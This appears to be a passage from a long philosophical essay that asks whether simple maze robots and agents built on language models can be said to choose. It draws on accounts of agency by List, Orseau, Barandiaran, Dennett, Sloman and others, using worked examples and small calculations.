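List's March 2025 revision reduces the problem in two ways. It now requires the view of a system as a choosing agent to be "explanatorily superior" rather than indispensable, and that view might remain superior after somebody has read the code. A software engineer can know how the transistors work and still find it better to talk about files and windows. List also says that a good explanation can indicate agency without being what agency consists in. He compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive, although losing the licence would not make them any worse at it.

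However, if a good explanation is only evidence, other evidence may be better. List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target or rankings of possible outcomes. The planning robot's program contains a map, a destination and a ranking of routes. By these definitions the robot has simple beliefs and desires, and reading the code establishes this more firmly than any amount of watching the robot. List could still deny that the robot has real alternatives, but he could no longer deny that it is an agent just because a table of turns would predict its runs.

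A system can also pass the test too easily when nobody understands it well. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports a study in which the philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela concluded that two agents powered by large language models meet all three conditions. Attributing goals to such agents may well be the best way to predict their behavior at present, but this is partly because nobody can explain much about the underlying networks.

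### Putting odds on agency

Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer and calculate how. Their observer watches a system and compares two groups of descriptions. A device description gives an action for each situation, and an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly does what is best for reaching it. If the observer starts with even odds, then:

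```
probability of agent = G / (G + D)
```

G is the probability that the weighted combination of agent descriptions assigns to what the system did, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

They tried this with a triangle moving on a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle could respond only to the square in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of square and four possible moves, that makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion fixed rules, and the device descriptions also allowed for occasional departures from a rule. As an agent, it could be heading for any of the four balloons, again with some mistakes. The scores below measure how badly each group of descriptions predicted the moves, so lower is better:

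| Movement | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The scores are logarithmic, so a gap of 6.85 for the straight route means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the odds still favour an agent because the balloon was hard to reach through any simple reaction. Random movement fits both groups badly.

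These results depend on which goals the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues allowed only balloons as goals, so they could not describe the wall-follower as an agent that wants to avoid walls, though they mention that this description is tempting. In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then switch to a different one. It scored 64.49 as a device and 92.14 as an agent with a single fixed goal, so the device description won with the lower score. When the researchers let agents change goals, the agent score fell to 30.30 and the agent description won, although the triangle's moves were the same.

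The small maze allows a similar calculation. Suppose an observer puts the exit at D1, D2 and E on successive mornings, tells a robot where it is each time, and sees the robot drive straight there. If the robot is an agent that heads for the exit, these three runs were certain, so G is 1. If it is a device, suppose it has a table with one destination for each position of the exit. Only one of the 3³ = 27 possible tables produces all three runs. If the observer thought the tables equally likely, D is 1/27 and the probability of an agent is 27/28, or about 96 per cent.

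The planning robot and the table robot both get 96 per cent. Somebody who had read the table beforehand would know which of the 27 it was, so D would be 1 and the probability would drop to one half. Somebody who had worked out all three runs from the planning robot's code would also get one half. The probability is a reasonable measure of how much the idea of a goal helps an observer who doesn't know the program, but it would be a strange measure of whether the robot chose, since reading a program does not change what the robot does when it runs.

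Orseau and colleagues also consider an observer who allows every possible program as a device and gives shorter programs more weight. One of these programs could contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device would take only a fixed number of extra bits, however many mazes the observer tried. The successful device description would then be a planner labelled as a device, which is the worry in List's footnote. To limit this, they suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

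### Moving the boundary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on a frame of reference. They use a common definition, under which a system has agency if it has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. In their view, somebody has to decide what counts as meeting each condition, and that decision is arbitrary.

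Suppose the builder moves the alternating robot's bit from the chip to a lamp on the ceiling. The robot switches the lamp on by radio after each left turn at a fork and off after each right turn, and it checks the lamp with a light sensor when it reaches the next fork. It drives the same corridors as before.

If we count only the robot as the system, the lamp is part of its surroundings. The robot turns right whenever the lamp is on and left whenever it is off, so it doesn't produce the alternation by itself or change how it responds. If we count the lamp as part of the system too, the alternation comes from inside the system, which can reach the same fork twice in the same way and leave by different corridors. Someone who counts any such change as adapting will say that this larger system adapts.

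Suppose the builder wants the robot to get out, and flips the lamp by hand whenever the robot returns to S. If the robot first turns left, it comes back from D1, the builder flips the lamp, and the robot goes right at A, left at B and out. If we draw the system's boundary to include the builder, the system has a goal and corrects its own mistakes, but the robot alone has no such goal.

The answer depends on where we draw the boundary, but it need not be arbitrary. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving fast relative to the track, and both are facts. Each boundary likewise picks out a different system, and we can ask whether that system compares outcomes. The robot does not, with or without the lamp. A system that includes the builder might, because the builder might. If the planning robot's program ran on an office computer that radioed each turn to the wheels,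 the vehicle alone would compare nothing, but the vehicle and the computer together would compare three routes.

Abel and colleagues expect readers to treat the boundary as a special case, and they argue that goals depend on a frame too. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of keeping it at 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. A goal under which all outcomes are equally valuable fits any behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore does not determine a system's goal, which is why the observer on the grid had to decide which goals to consider. Other facts about the system might determine it, however. The planning robot's destination is stored in its memory, and changing that entry changes where the robot goes. Abel and colleagues say they have neither a precise definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim. They suggest that one way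 to pick a frame would be to ask, as Dennett does, which one predicts or explains best.

### What people say about machines

How people talk about machines is a separate question from how they should. Ebert and Wegner found that people rate random behaviour as more freely chosen. Beliefs about consciousness also seem to matter. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, which criticises List, cites a 2015 study by Shepherd in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. None of the tests above refers to consciousness, and List treats it as separate from free will.

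Young children may attribute choice more readily. In *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, Flanagan, Rottman and Howard showed videos to 32 children aged 5 to 7. They randomly assigned each child to watch either Robovie, a humanoid toy robot about 35 centimetres tall, or Billy, a boy about the children's age. A narrator explained that Robovie's program made it play science games, or that Billy played them because his parents were scientists. In both versions, the children heard that the character only played the science game, even when other games were there.

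The children then saw three situations with a science game and a history game. In one, nothing stood in the way of playing the science game. In another, playing it would hurt another child's feelings. In the third, it was broken. Each time, the children predicted which game the character would play and said whether the character "chose to" or "had to" play it.

| Situation | Prediction for Billy | Prediction for Robovie | "Chose to" or "had to", for both |
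|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | science | science | no clear majority |
| Science game would hurt feelings | history | no clear majority | no clear majority |
| Science game broken | history | history | mostly "had to" |

How often the children said "chose to" did not differ significantly between Billy and Robovie in any of the three situations. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that children can regard a programmed action as chosen, and that compatibilism may therefore be part of how people ordinarily think.

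The evidence for this is weak. With only about 16 children in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. An even split between "chose to" and "had to" might mean that half the children saw a choice, or that many were guessing. The answers were no clearer for Billy, which surprised the researchers. The story about his parents may have made him seem as constrained as the robot.

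The answers about the broken game are clearer. Most children expected Robovie to go against its program and play the history game, but they said it had to. This fits the thin view of choice, under which a robot at a bend has no choice because there is only one way to go.

The children's expectations of Billy and Robovie differed only when the science game would hurt somebody. They expected Billy to switch games but were divided about Robovie, a statistically significant difference. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought the robot could not recognise a moral reason or did not care about one.

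## Does a chooser need aims of its own?

A robot that didn't care about anybody's feelings could still be a chooser on McCarthy's and Drescher's accounts, as long as it used a preference to compare outcomes. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) take a similar view in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. Their agent models the world, predicts the result of each action, and can reliably take the best one. They assume that it has fixed values, wherever these came from. The planning robot meets these conditions in a modest way. Some biologists and philosophers would say that it still doesn't choose because it has no aims of its own, but they disagree about what would make an aim its own.

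### Keeping oneself going

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for agency. A system must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. It must be the active source of what it does there, and it must regulate this activity by norms that come from its own organisation. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother does the warming, so it is not the kitten's action. A person with Parkinson's disease supplies the energy for their tremors, but the tremors serve no norm of theirs, so they are not actions either. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

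A bacterium's norms come from the way its parts depend on one another. Chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the reactions need. Each process would run down without the others, and all of them need food from outside. So there is something the bacterium ought to do and can fail to do, although nobody set it a target. A planet, by contrast, cannot fail to follow the laws of physics. In a later paper, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran writes that in systems like the bacterium, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

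The planning robot's parts would last for years unused, and its destination is an entry in its memory. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function is not a good model of an agent. They also require an agent to act as a whole and not under the control of one internal module, whereas the robot's turns come from a chip that would do the same calculation outside the robot. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, similarly object to explanations that attribute what an organism causes to its parts alone.

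But an agent in this sense need not compare outcomes. In a simple model, a bacterium swims in a directed way while food is scarce and tumbles at random when the food concentration reaches a threshold. It counts as an agent even though it only follows a situation-action rule with a random element. The planning robot does compare outcomes, but it is not an agent in this sense. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency, not choice, so their account counts against the robot only if a chooser must be an agent.

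The model of the bacterium appears in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (Farnsworth, 2017), which addresses choice directly. Farnsworth requires a system to have more than one option, to predict from a model of itself where each would lead, and to select one using a goal it generates internally. The planning robot does some of this predicting but fails his test because people built its body and supplied its goal. For the same reason, he regards robots that explore other planets as tools, like very sophisticated hammers. He thinks a Mars rover and its human design team together seem to have the independence he requires, but the rover alone does not.

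There is no obvious reason why a chooser should have to build itself. Suppose a machine assembled itself from scrap metal, with the same body, map and program as the planning robot. It would make the same comparison at S and drive the same run. If the two robots differ only in their histories, it is hard to believe that only one of them chose the route. Barandiaran and colleagues can avoid this problem because they ask how a system keeps itself going now. They also do not require the system to be alive. They suggest that habits or patterns of brain activity might sustain themselves in a similar way, and that robots might one day do so too.

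### Owning a reason

Philosophers of action often distinguish full action from "mere activity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* surveys several ways to draw this distinction. For Candace Vogler, an action is a series of steps towards an end point. For example, somebody chops nuts because they are making a salad, and it would be irrational to keep chopping once the salad is finished. The planning robot's run has this structure, since the robot turns left at B as a step towards E and stops there.

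Christine Korsgaard asks for more. She distinguishes an act, such as setting the table, from an action, which includes the act's purpose, such as setting the table to be ready before the guests arrive. A general principle connects the act with its purpose. In her view, the action belongs to a person only if the person as a whole produces it, and not just one strong desire. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a colony of pea-sized aliens impersonating a human. If one alien whispers "left" and another then whispers "right", the impostor lurches about, so the aliens need a shared principle to act as one person.

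A robot could have the same trouble. Suppose one circuit steers it towards the exit, another towards a charging point at D1, and the stronger signal controls the motors. At A, the two circuits pull in opposite directions, and the robot might turn back and forth as the signals change. The planning robot avoids this because a single comparison determines its route. It even has a general principle, to take the shortest way out. But Korsgaard also requires agents to identify with their principles, and the robot has no attitude to its principle.

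Harry Frankfurt proposed that a desire is fully someone's own if they also want that desire to move them. The builder could try to give the robot an aim of its own in this way, by adding a second line of code that ranks "preferring short routes" above "preferring long routes". But Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that we can then ask what makes the second desire the person's own, and we could ask the same about the second line of code. J. David Velleman tries to end this regress with an aim that no agent can disown. Someone can disown a remark by blaming alcohol, but in Velleman's view they cannot disown the aim of acting for reasons and still be an agent. He describes this aim, roughly, as wanting one's actions to make sense to oneself. The planning robot's program checks whether a route is short, and nothing in it corresponds to this aim.

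These accounts may describe something more demanding than choice. A smoker who disowns their craving still chooses between two brands at the counter. Korsgaard could reply that the smoker can endorse or reject the craving, while the robot cannot endorse or reject anything. That is a real difference, but it concerns what else the smoker can do, not how they select a brand.

Korsgaard's critics have asked why someone couldn't be a slacker who acts aimlessly and ignores the standards of full agency. Part of her answer is that we have to get things done, and can do so only by acting as a whole. The planning robot has no such needs, since it could stand at S for a month without harm.

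### Being aware of the options

Someone might instead hold that choosing requires conscious awareness of the options. On this view, a chooser at A must be aware of both corridors and of being able to take either. A turn that a camera signal produces without anyone's awareness is no more a choice than the widening of a pupil in the dark. This view fits how choosing feels. *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025) begins with the experience of acting on our own goals, values and reasons, which differs from the experience of something just happening to us. Adlam and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulakova and colleagues in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had alternative actions that led to different outcomes. That is evidence about the experience of choosing, but it doesn't show that choosing requires that experience.

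Helen Steward, a philosopher who defends the agency of animals, requires an agent to have some form of consciousness but not to be aware of its options. *A Metaphysics for Freedom #3* (2020), a blog post on her book, lists her conditions for agency. An agent can move at least part of what we are inclined to think of as its body. It is "a centre of some form of subjectivity". It has at least simple states such as trying, wanting or perceiving, and it settles certain matters about how its body moves. A dog could meet all these conditions without thinking about its alternatives. According to Philosophy Now's review of the book, Steward prefers the word "settle" because libertarians have concentrated too much on deciding and choosing.

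The planning robot fails Steward's test if it has no subjective point of view. It would also fail if determinism were true, as would every dog and person. According to the publisher's note in the Diversity Reading List's entry on *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, Steward holds that determinism is incompatible with agency itself, in animals as well as in people. She does not regard her conditions as just one possible definition. In *Animal Agency* (2009), she argues from developmental psychology that children acquire a basic concept of agency very early, before they have full concepts of states such as belief. This may show that the concept is natural to us, but a natural concept can still misrepresent what agency requires, or be unclear when applied to machines children have never encountered.

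"Awareness" can also mean two things. In a weak sense, a robot is aware of both corridors if its program can compare them, store the result and report it. The planning robot could display "Left at A ends in a wall, so I am going right." In a strong sense, a robot is aware only if facing the two corridors feels like something to it. The message is not evidence of such a feeling, because a builder could make the fixed-rule robot display the same words. Farnsworth sets many other requirements but thinks that consciousness is not necessary.

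The strong requirement also seems to exclude some ordinary choices. People say "big" or "large" without being aware of having considered both, and we still speak of their choice of words. A defender can answer that the speaker is conscious and could have paid attention to the alternatives. But then a chooser only has to be conscious in general, even if it isn't aware of the options each time, and the defender needs to explain what consciousness contributes to choices made without that awareness.

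### A battery and a charging point

Suppose the builder gives the planning robot an old battery and puts a charging point at D1. The direct run from S to E takes three corridors, and the run via the charger, S-A-D1-A-B-E, takes five. The battery will certainly last for two corridors, and the program estimates the probability, p, that it will last for three. After charging, the robot is certain to reach E.

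The program gives 10 points for getting out, takes off 10 for running flat, and takes off 1 for each corridor. If the battery dies in the last corridor of the direct run, that corridor still counts. The program then calculates expected utility, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up:

```
direct:              10p − 10(1 − p) − 3  =  20p − 13
by way of charger:   10 − 5               =  5
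```

The direct run scores higher only if p is above 0.9. When p is 0.95 it scores 6, so the robot turns right at A. When p is 0.8 it scores 3, so the robot turns left and charges first.

This looks like prudence, but the penalty for running flat is just another number in the program. If the builder changed it from −10 to +10, the direct run would score 7 whatever the state of the battery, and the robot would set off for E even when it was very likely to run flat. The program would not register this as an error. If the battery did run flat, the robot would stop in the corridor, with its map and program undamaged, until somebody took it to be recharged.

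Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent must "benefit" or "suffer" from its actions in a way that is relevant to its continued activity. A robot with a flat battery stops driving, so it meets this requirement to a small degree. The builder could make it meet the requirement more fully by storing its program and map in memory that is erased when the power runs out. The program would then steer the robot to the charger, and charging would keep the program running. If the builder now rewarded the robot for letting its battery run flat, the robot would soon erase its own program. There would be something wrong with that reward regardless of what the program contained, just as there is something wrong with a bacterium that swims away from food.

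This second robot seems to have a small stake in where it goes. The stake comes from how its processes depend on one another, not from the extra number. By Barandiaran and colleagues' standard, one could still object that a central program applies a norm somebody else fixed, and that the robot's body would survive without it. They admit that their definition is incomplete, and they leave open how to treat reflexes, which can help an organism while working independently of the rest of it.

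Having something at stake does not change how the robot selects a route. Given the same battery reading, both robots do the same sum and make the same turn at A. Something can also maintain itself without selecting anything. Adlam and colleagues mention Michael Levin's argument that even a memory can count as an agent, since a traumatic memory can preserve itself in the brain despite a person's efforts to suppress it, but hardly anyone would say that the memory chooses. Running flat would matter to the robot in a further sense if it were painful, but having a battery does not make the robot feel pain.

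### Choosing a rule and choosing a turn

Even a robot with a stake in the outcome runs a program that somebody wrote. A philosophy course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi mentions that it seems absurd to ask whether a robot can be programmed to act of its own accord. The question does sound absurd if programming a robot means telling it what to do at each fork, but the planning robot's programmer gave it only a general rule, to take the shortest way out.

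Suppose the programmer finishes the robot's program in January. In June, a gardener plants a hedge maze and loads a map of it into the robot, which then turns left at the fourth fork. The programmer did not choose that turn, because the maze did not exist when they wrote the program. The gardener may not know the shortest route.

This doesn't yet show that the planning robot chose the turn. The fixed-rule robot's programmer has never seen the hedge maze either, and perhaps nobody chooses the turn when that robot goes right in the maze. The case is stronger for the planning robot because the comparison that led to its left turn took place in the robot, in June.

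People also make choices under rules that somebody else chose. If a company tells its staff to buy the cheapest train ticket, the company chooses the rule, and the employee who looks up the trains chooses the 9.40. The employee could also ignore the rule and travel first class. The employee therefore makes two choices, one to follow the rule and one to take the 9.40, while the planning robot can make only the second kind.

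The robot did not choose its aim of getting out, but people did not choose their first aims either, which came from natural selection and upbringing. Parents may plan for their child to play chess, and the child still chooses which opening to play. So the fact that a programmer planned the robot's aim, while nobody planned the aims we got from natural selection, does not rule out the robot's choosing.

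A more important difference is that people can revise their aims, as the child may do by giving up chess at fifteen. Farnsworth treats this as a matter of degree and counts how many levels of goals a system has. His model bacterium has one, because it seeks food with settings it cannot change. If it could adjust those settings according to a plan of its own, it would have two. A builder could give the battery robot a second level by having it count the mazes it finishes each week and adjust the penalty for running out of charge to raise that number. The robot would then set one of its own preferences, but it would not set the goal of finishing mazes.

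Adding more levels would leave the same problem at the top level. Farnsworth argues that any system's highest goal, including a person's, must come from chance, natural selection or design. So if a highest goal from outside is enough to show that the robot doesn't choose, it also shows that people don't choose.

### Choosing without blame

Suppose the battery robot turns left at A to charge and runs over the hand of someone painting the wall at D1. We can say that the robot chose the corridor but doesn't deserve blame. Its program contains nothing about hands, and it cannot understand a complaint or take more care because of one. Adlam and colleagues describe John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that responsible agents must be able to recognise and respond to reasons for or against their actions. The robot responds to distances and battery charge, but not to the fact that someone is in the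 way.

The painter has a better complaint against the builder, who fitted no bumper, or against whoever sent the robot in without checking the maze. Saying that the robot chose the corridor doesn't excuse either of them, just as we hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite even though the dog may choose which visitor to bite.

Korsgaard connects action and responsibility more closely. She wants an action to belong to its agent in a way that lets us hold the agent responsible for it. If choosing means acting in that full sense, a robot that nobody can blame has not chosen. But in everyday life we often separate choice from responsibility. Potter compares someone who steals bread because it is the only way to feed their family with someone who steals it for fun. Potter says both exercise some agency but the first has less control, and that most societies are more likely to blame the second.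 Even if we don't blame the first thief at all, we can still say they chose to take the bread.

People can also be to blame for something they did not choose. The builder may never have thought to fit the bumper, and the painter could still reasonably blame them for the injury.

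## Is there a line between mechanism and agency?

The painter might say that the battery robot chose nothing because it is only a mechanism, like the bedside lamp. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what the robot has that the lamp lacks. Agency might begin with a single capacity that a system either has or lacks. It might instead increase gradually, with no particular starting point. Or the word might cover several abilities, so that a system can have some without the others.

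### A line at comparing actions

Adlam and colleagues use deliberation to separate agency from mechanism. In their example, someone must choose between walking to campus and taking the bus when the chance of rain is 0.8. Exercise adds 5 points and getting wet subtracts 10, so walking scores −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't, an average of −3. If the bus scores higher, the rational choice is to take it. Of the five robots, only the planning robot does anything similar.

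Adlam and colleagues argue that this concept of agency can mark a real physical difference, though they don't claim it is the only correct one. To compare two turns, a program has to start from the same map twice, once for each turn. An ordinary chip does this easily because it can read stored data repeatedly. In quantum physics, however, the no-cloning theorem rules out any process that can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown state. If the robot's map were such a state and the robot had only one copy, working out where a left turn leads would alter the map, and reversing the alteration would erase the answer. A system that makes a single calculation and acts on it does not need a second copy. Adlam and colleagues also show that even with unlimited copies, no purely quantum process could reliably carry out the better of two actions.

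In a purely quantum system, then, the line between mechanism and agency is sharp. But the maze robots run on ordinary chips, and Adlam and colleagues accept that for ordinary systems the distinction is a matter of degree.

We can easily design a robot that falls in between. Suppose a robot has a complete map, but at each fork its program checks only where the right turn leads. The robot goes right unless that way ends in a wall, in which case it goes left. It turns right at A, finds that a right turn at B would lead to the dead end at D2, and goes left to the exit. Its program predicts a result and acts on the prediction, but it never compares two results, so the robot would go left at B even if that way also ended in a wall.

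Reliability also comes in degrees. Suppose the builder makes the planning robot's turns partly random, using the temperature formula from the model of the mice. For a robot that reaches A from S, a right turn leaves two corridors to the exit and a left turn leaves four. If each remaining corridor costs one point, the right turn is worth 2 points more, so:

```
chance of turning right at A = 1 / (1 + e^(−2/τ))
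```

When τ is 0.5, the robot turns right about 98 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 73 per cent when τ is 2 and to 52.5 per cent when τ is 20, which is barely different from the random robot. Adlam and colleagues allow an agent some randomness, as long as its selection is not entirely random. The robot's behaviour changes smoothly as τ rises, so any minimum level of reliability would be set by convention.

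The fixed-rule robot is still not a borderline case, because its program makes no predictions. A capacity can come in degrees and yet be absent from some systems. McCarthy (2000) also wrote that free will is not all-or-nothing, and that some agents have more of it than others or have different kinds, although his later theory depends on a single condition, whether the agent compares consequences.

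### Testing actions in imagination

Dennett treats the difference between mechanism and agency as gradual. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes his four kinds of creature, which all improve by producing variations and keeping the ones that work. Darwinian creatures improve only over generations, through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn during their lives, by repeating actions that turned out well. Popperian creatures can test an action in imagination and discard it if the result looks bad. Gregorian creatures use what others have discovered, especially through language.

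If the builder takes the place of natural selection, the fixed-rule, random, alternating and backtracking robots are all Darwinian. The robot that learns values for its turns is Skinnerian, and the planning robot is Popperian.

Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls these kinds "just cartoons or caricatures of actual kinds of minds". He thinks evolution moved between them gradually, with plateaus along the way, and gives an intermediate case. A rat that falls ill once after eating an unfamiliar food may avoid it from then on. This is much faster than learning through many failures, but the rat doesn't have to imagine eating the food and becoming ill again, since the smell alone can put it off. Dennett describes this as a simple substitute for a model of the world, and points out that it makes the rat easy to trick.

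The backtracking robot's marks are a similar substitute. They misled it when the exit moved to D1, much as a harmless food with the wrong smell would mislead the rat.

Godfrey-Smith argues that Dennett sometimes defines Popperian creatures too broadly, including any creature that uses information to filter which actions it tries first. By that standard, the backtracking robot would qualify because of its marks. So would an animal that has only learned that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. Godfrey-Smith thinks a Popperian creature must be able to assess an action's consequences internally, which excludes the backtracking robot.

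He also doubts that the kinds form a single sequence. The early part of the order fits the evidence reasonably well. Many animals can learn that one event predicts another. Fewer have been shown to learn from the results of their own actions, and those that do also seem to have the simpler ability. After that, the abilities branch. Bees can learn to pick the larger of two shapes and then apply the rule to shapes of other sizes. It takes a different ability to see the wind shake fruit from a tree and realise that one could shake the branch oneself. Alex Taylor and colleagues tested New Caledonian crows on a puzzle box that called for the same kind of inference. The crows did not make it, but two-year-old children did. An animal might be good at learning abstract rules and poor at reasoning about causes, or the reverse.

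Builders can depart from Dennett's order even more easily than evolution can. The planning robot tests routes in advance but never learns from rewards, so it is Popperian without being Skinnerian. In the hedge maze it also uses a map that a gardener made, which gives it a small share of the Gregorian creature's advantage. *Some different ways to think* orders minds by a different feature, the development of inner representation.

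### Five classes of agent

AI researchers have a sequence of their own. Adlam and colleagues summarise a later version of Russell and Norvig's classification, which has five classes:

| Class | What it does | Maze robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Applies fixed rules to what it senses now | Fixed-rule, random |
| Model-based reflex | Also keeps a simple internal model | Backtracking |
| Goal-based | Checks whether an action would achieve a goal | A planner that stops at the first route out |
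| Utility-based | Scores the possible outcomes and takes the best | Planning |
| Learning | Improves with experience | The robot that learns from rewards |

A robot vacuum that turns whenever it meets an obstacle is a simple reflex agent. If it also tracks where it has been, to avoid cleaning the same spot twice, it is a model-based reflex agent. A robot taxi is goal-based if it compares routes until it finds one that gets there on time, and utility-based if it also weighs time against cost and comfort.

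The alternating robot is hard to classify. It is closest to the model-based class because, like the backtracking robot, it applies a rule to something it has stored, but it stores only one bit recording its last turn, which is hardly a model of the maze. The planning robot is a very simple utility-based agent, since its score depends only on the number of corridors. The battery robot fits the utility-based class better because it weighs distance against the risk of running out of charge.

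The random robot shouldn't rank above the fixed-rule robot, because it has no more memory or foresight, although it can escape from mazes that trap the fixed-rule robot forever. If we instead ranked the robots by whether they could have turned differently in exactly the same circumstances, the random robot would come first and the planning robot would tie with the fixed-rule robot.

A builder can add learning to an agent of any other class on the list. The robot that learns values for its turns is otherwise a reflex agent, and the planning robot does not learn.

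Russell and Norvig's classification also doesn't show where agency begins. All five of its categories are kinds of agent, and the standard example of the simplest kind is a thermostat.

### Sloman's many distinctions

In "How to dispose of the free will issue", a post in AIList Digest (1988), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argued that it is a mistake to look for one well-defined distinction between systems whose choices are free and systems whose choices are not. He thought that anyone who examines possible designs in detail will find many smaller distinctions instead.

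Sloman listed about a dozen differences between systems, mostly to do with motives. One system might have a single top-level goal, such as winning a game, while another has several independent sources of motivation. Some systems can store two motives and compare them, but others always act on the latest one. A system might settle conflicts by adding up numbers or by following rules. Some can also examine their motives and change them.

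The maze robots could differ in all these ways. The planning robot has one goal, while the robot with separate circuits for the exit and the charger has two. The battery robot adds up points, but a builder could replace the sum with a rule to charge whenever the battery is below half. The version that adjusts its own penalty for running flat can change how it weighs its aims.

Sloman argued that each distinction defines its own notion of freedom, which he labelled free(1), free(2), free(3) and so on. If a robot is free(1) but not free(2), it makes no sense to ask whether it is really free. He compared this with asking whether something is alive, which is clear enough for mice and stones but much less so for viruses and complex molecules. Biologists can give "life" a precise technical meaning, but this won't show where the boundary of the ordinary word lies.

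Four of the distinctions that have come up in the maze show why one scale is not enough. Suppose the random robot's tosses are genuinely undetermined:

| Robot | Could have turned differently | Has internal state | Predicts results | Learns from results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule | no | no | no | no |
| Random | yes | no | no | no |
| Alternating, backtracking | no | yes | no | no |
| Planning | no | yes | yes | no |
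| Learning from rewards | no | yes | no | yes |

The fixed-rule robot has none of these properties, so it belongs below the others. The planning robot belongs above the alternating robot because it has the alternating robot's property and one more. But the random and planning robots each have a property the other lacks, so their order depends on which property matters more. Four yes-or-no properties allow 16 combinations, and at most five of them can be put in a sequence where each combination keeps all the properties of the one before it and adds at least one.

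In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) recalls an earlier design of hers that also separates agency from autonomy, which people often confuse. Modules for sensing, action and memory provide agency, while plans that set priorities provide autonomy. Under that division, a system could gain better priorities without new senses or actions.

Sloman was right that a list of designs need not contain one natural boundary, but some distinctions on the list may still be more relevant to choosing than others. Someone betting on the random robot's next turn needs to know about its coin, whereas redirecting a robot by telling it about a new exit depends on whether its program can use that information to predict where its turns lead. A robot with a single motive can still compare three routes, so many of Sloman's distinctions could matter a great deal to a person's freedom but very little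 to whether the planning robot selects a route.

He also did not object to the ordinary use of "free will." If someone asks whether you went of your own free will or were made to go, they want to know about a particular influence, and you can answer without knowing whether determinism is true.

### Agents built on language models

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a robot's wheels, and feeding the results back into the text. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how current agents can call tools, revise their plans and keep going until they judge a task complete.

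These agents combine features that the maze robots have separately. They usually involve chance, because the program samples the next token from the network's probabilities. Suppose an agent is driving a robot, and at fork A the network gives "right" a probability of 0.7 and "left" 0.3. Lowering the temperature makes the agent go right more often but doesn't change what the network calculates about the fork.

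Memory comes from the context, the text the network reads before producing each token. If the context includes "went west from A, dead end", the agent can avoid D1 on its next visit, as the backtracking robot does. If someone deletes that line and the agent has no other record, it may go west again.

Some systems also have the model write several plans, score each one and carry out the best. That can meet McCarthy's condition if the scores depend on the plans' expected results. If the scoring program only favours confident wording, the system doesn't compare the plans' results.

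In early 2025, Miehling and colleagues rated several systems on each of the three conditions in their definition of agency. They judged that a language model, despite its ability to converse, represents only associations between prompts and responses, whereas a self-driving car represents what its steering and braking will do. A robotic gripper can update its policy after a failed grasp, while the language model adapts only through its context.

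The rating for outcomes may be too low for present agents. Adlam and colleagues cite a proof by Richens and colleagues (2025) that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in a complex environment must in effect contain an accurate predictive model of that environment, however its developers trained it. An agent that succeeds at such tasks would therefore have more than associations between prompts and responses, though this would not show that it compares alternatives every time it acts.

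Ferreira draws a line between mechanism and agency, and treats agency above that line as a matter of degree. To count as an agent, a system needs at least some perception, intent, constraint, feedback and ability to weigh what matters in its situation. A language model that reasons fluently but has no lasting commitments can fall below the line.

On Ferreira's account, more advanced agents can also judge whether to act. For example, a personal assistant that receives an urgent warning from work, family messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours has to decide which to raise now and which can wait. The planning robot doesn't make this judgment, because somebody switches it on. Ferreira's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that these five elements mark the boundary better than another list would.

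In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They propose building a powerful AI system without agency that would explain observations and answer questions but pursue no goals of its own. A small version for the maze would have a map but no wheels and no destination. If asked about a left turn at A, it would report that the corridor ends in a wall. In McCarthy's terms, it would supply results without preferences. Bengio and colleagues also suggest limiting systems that do act, by narrowing their knowledge, restricting their actions or shortening how far ahead they can plan. A developer could adjust each of these separately.

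### Saying why

A language-model agent at A might write, "The western corridor is a dead end, so I choose the eastern one." This sentence alone is poor evidence of a choice. The model learned from text by people, who often explain their choices this way, so it could write the sentence without comparing the corridors.

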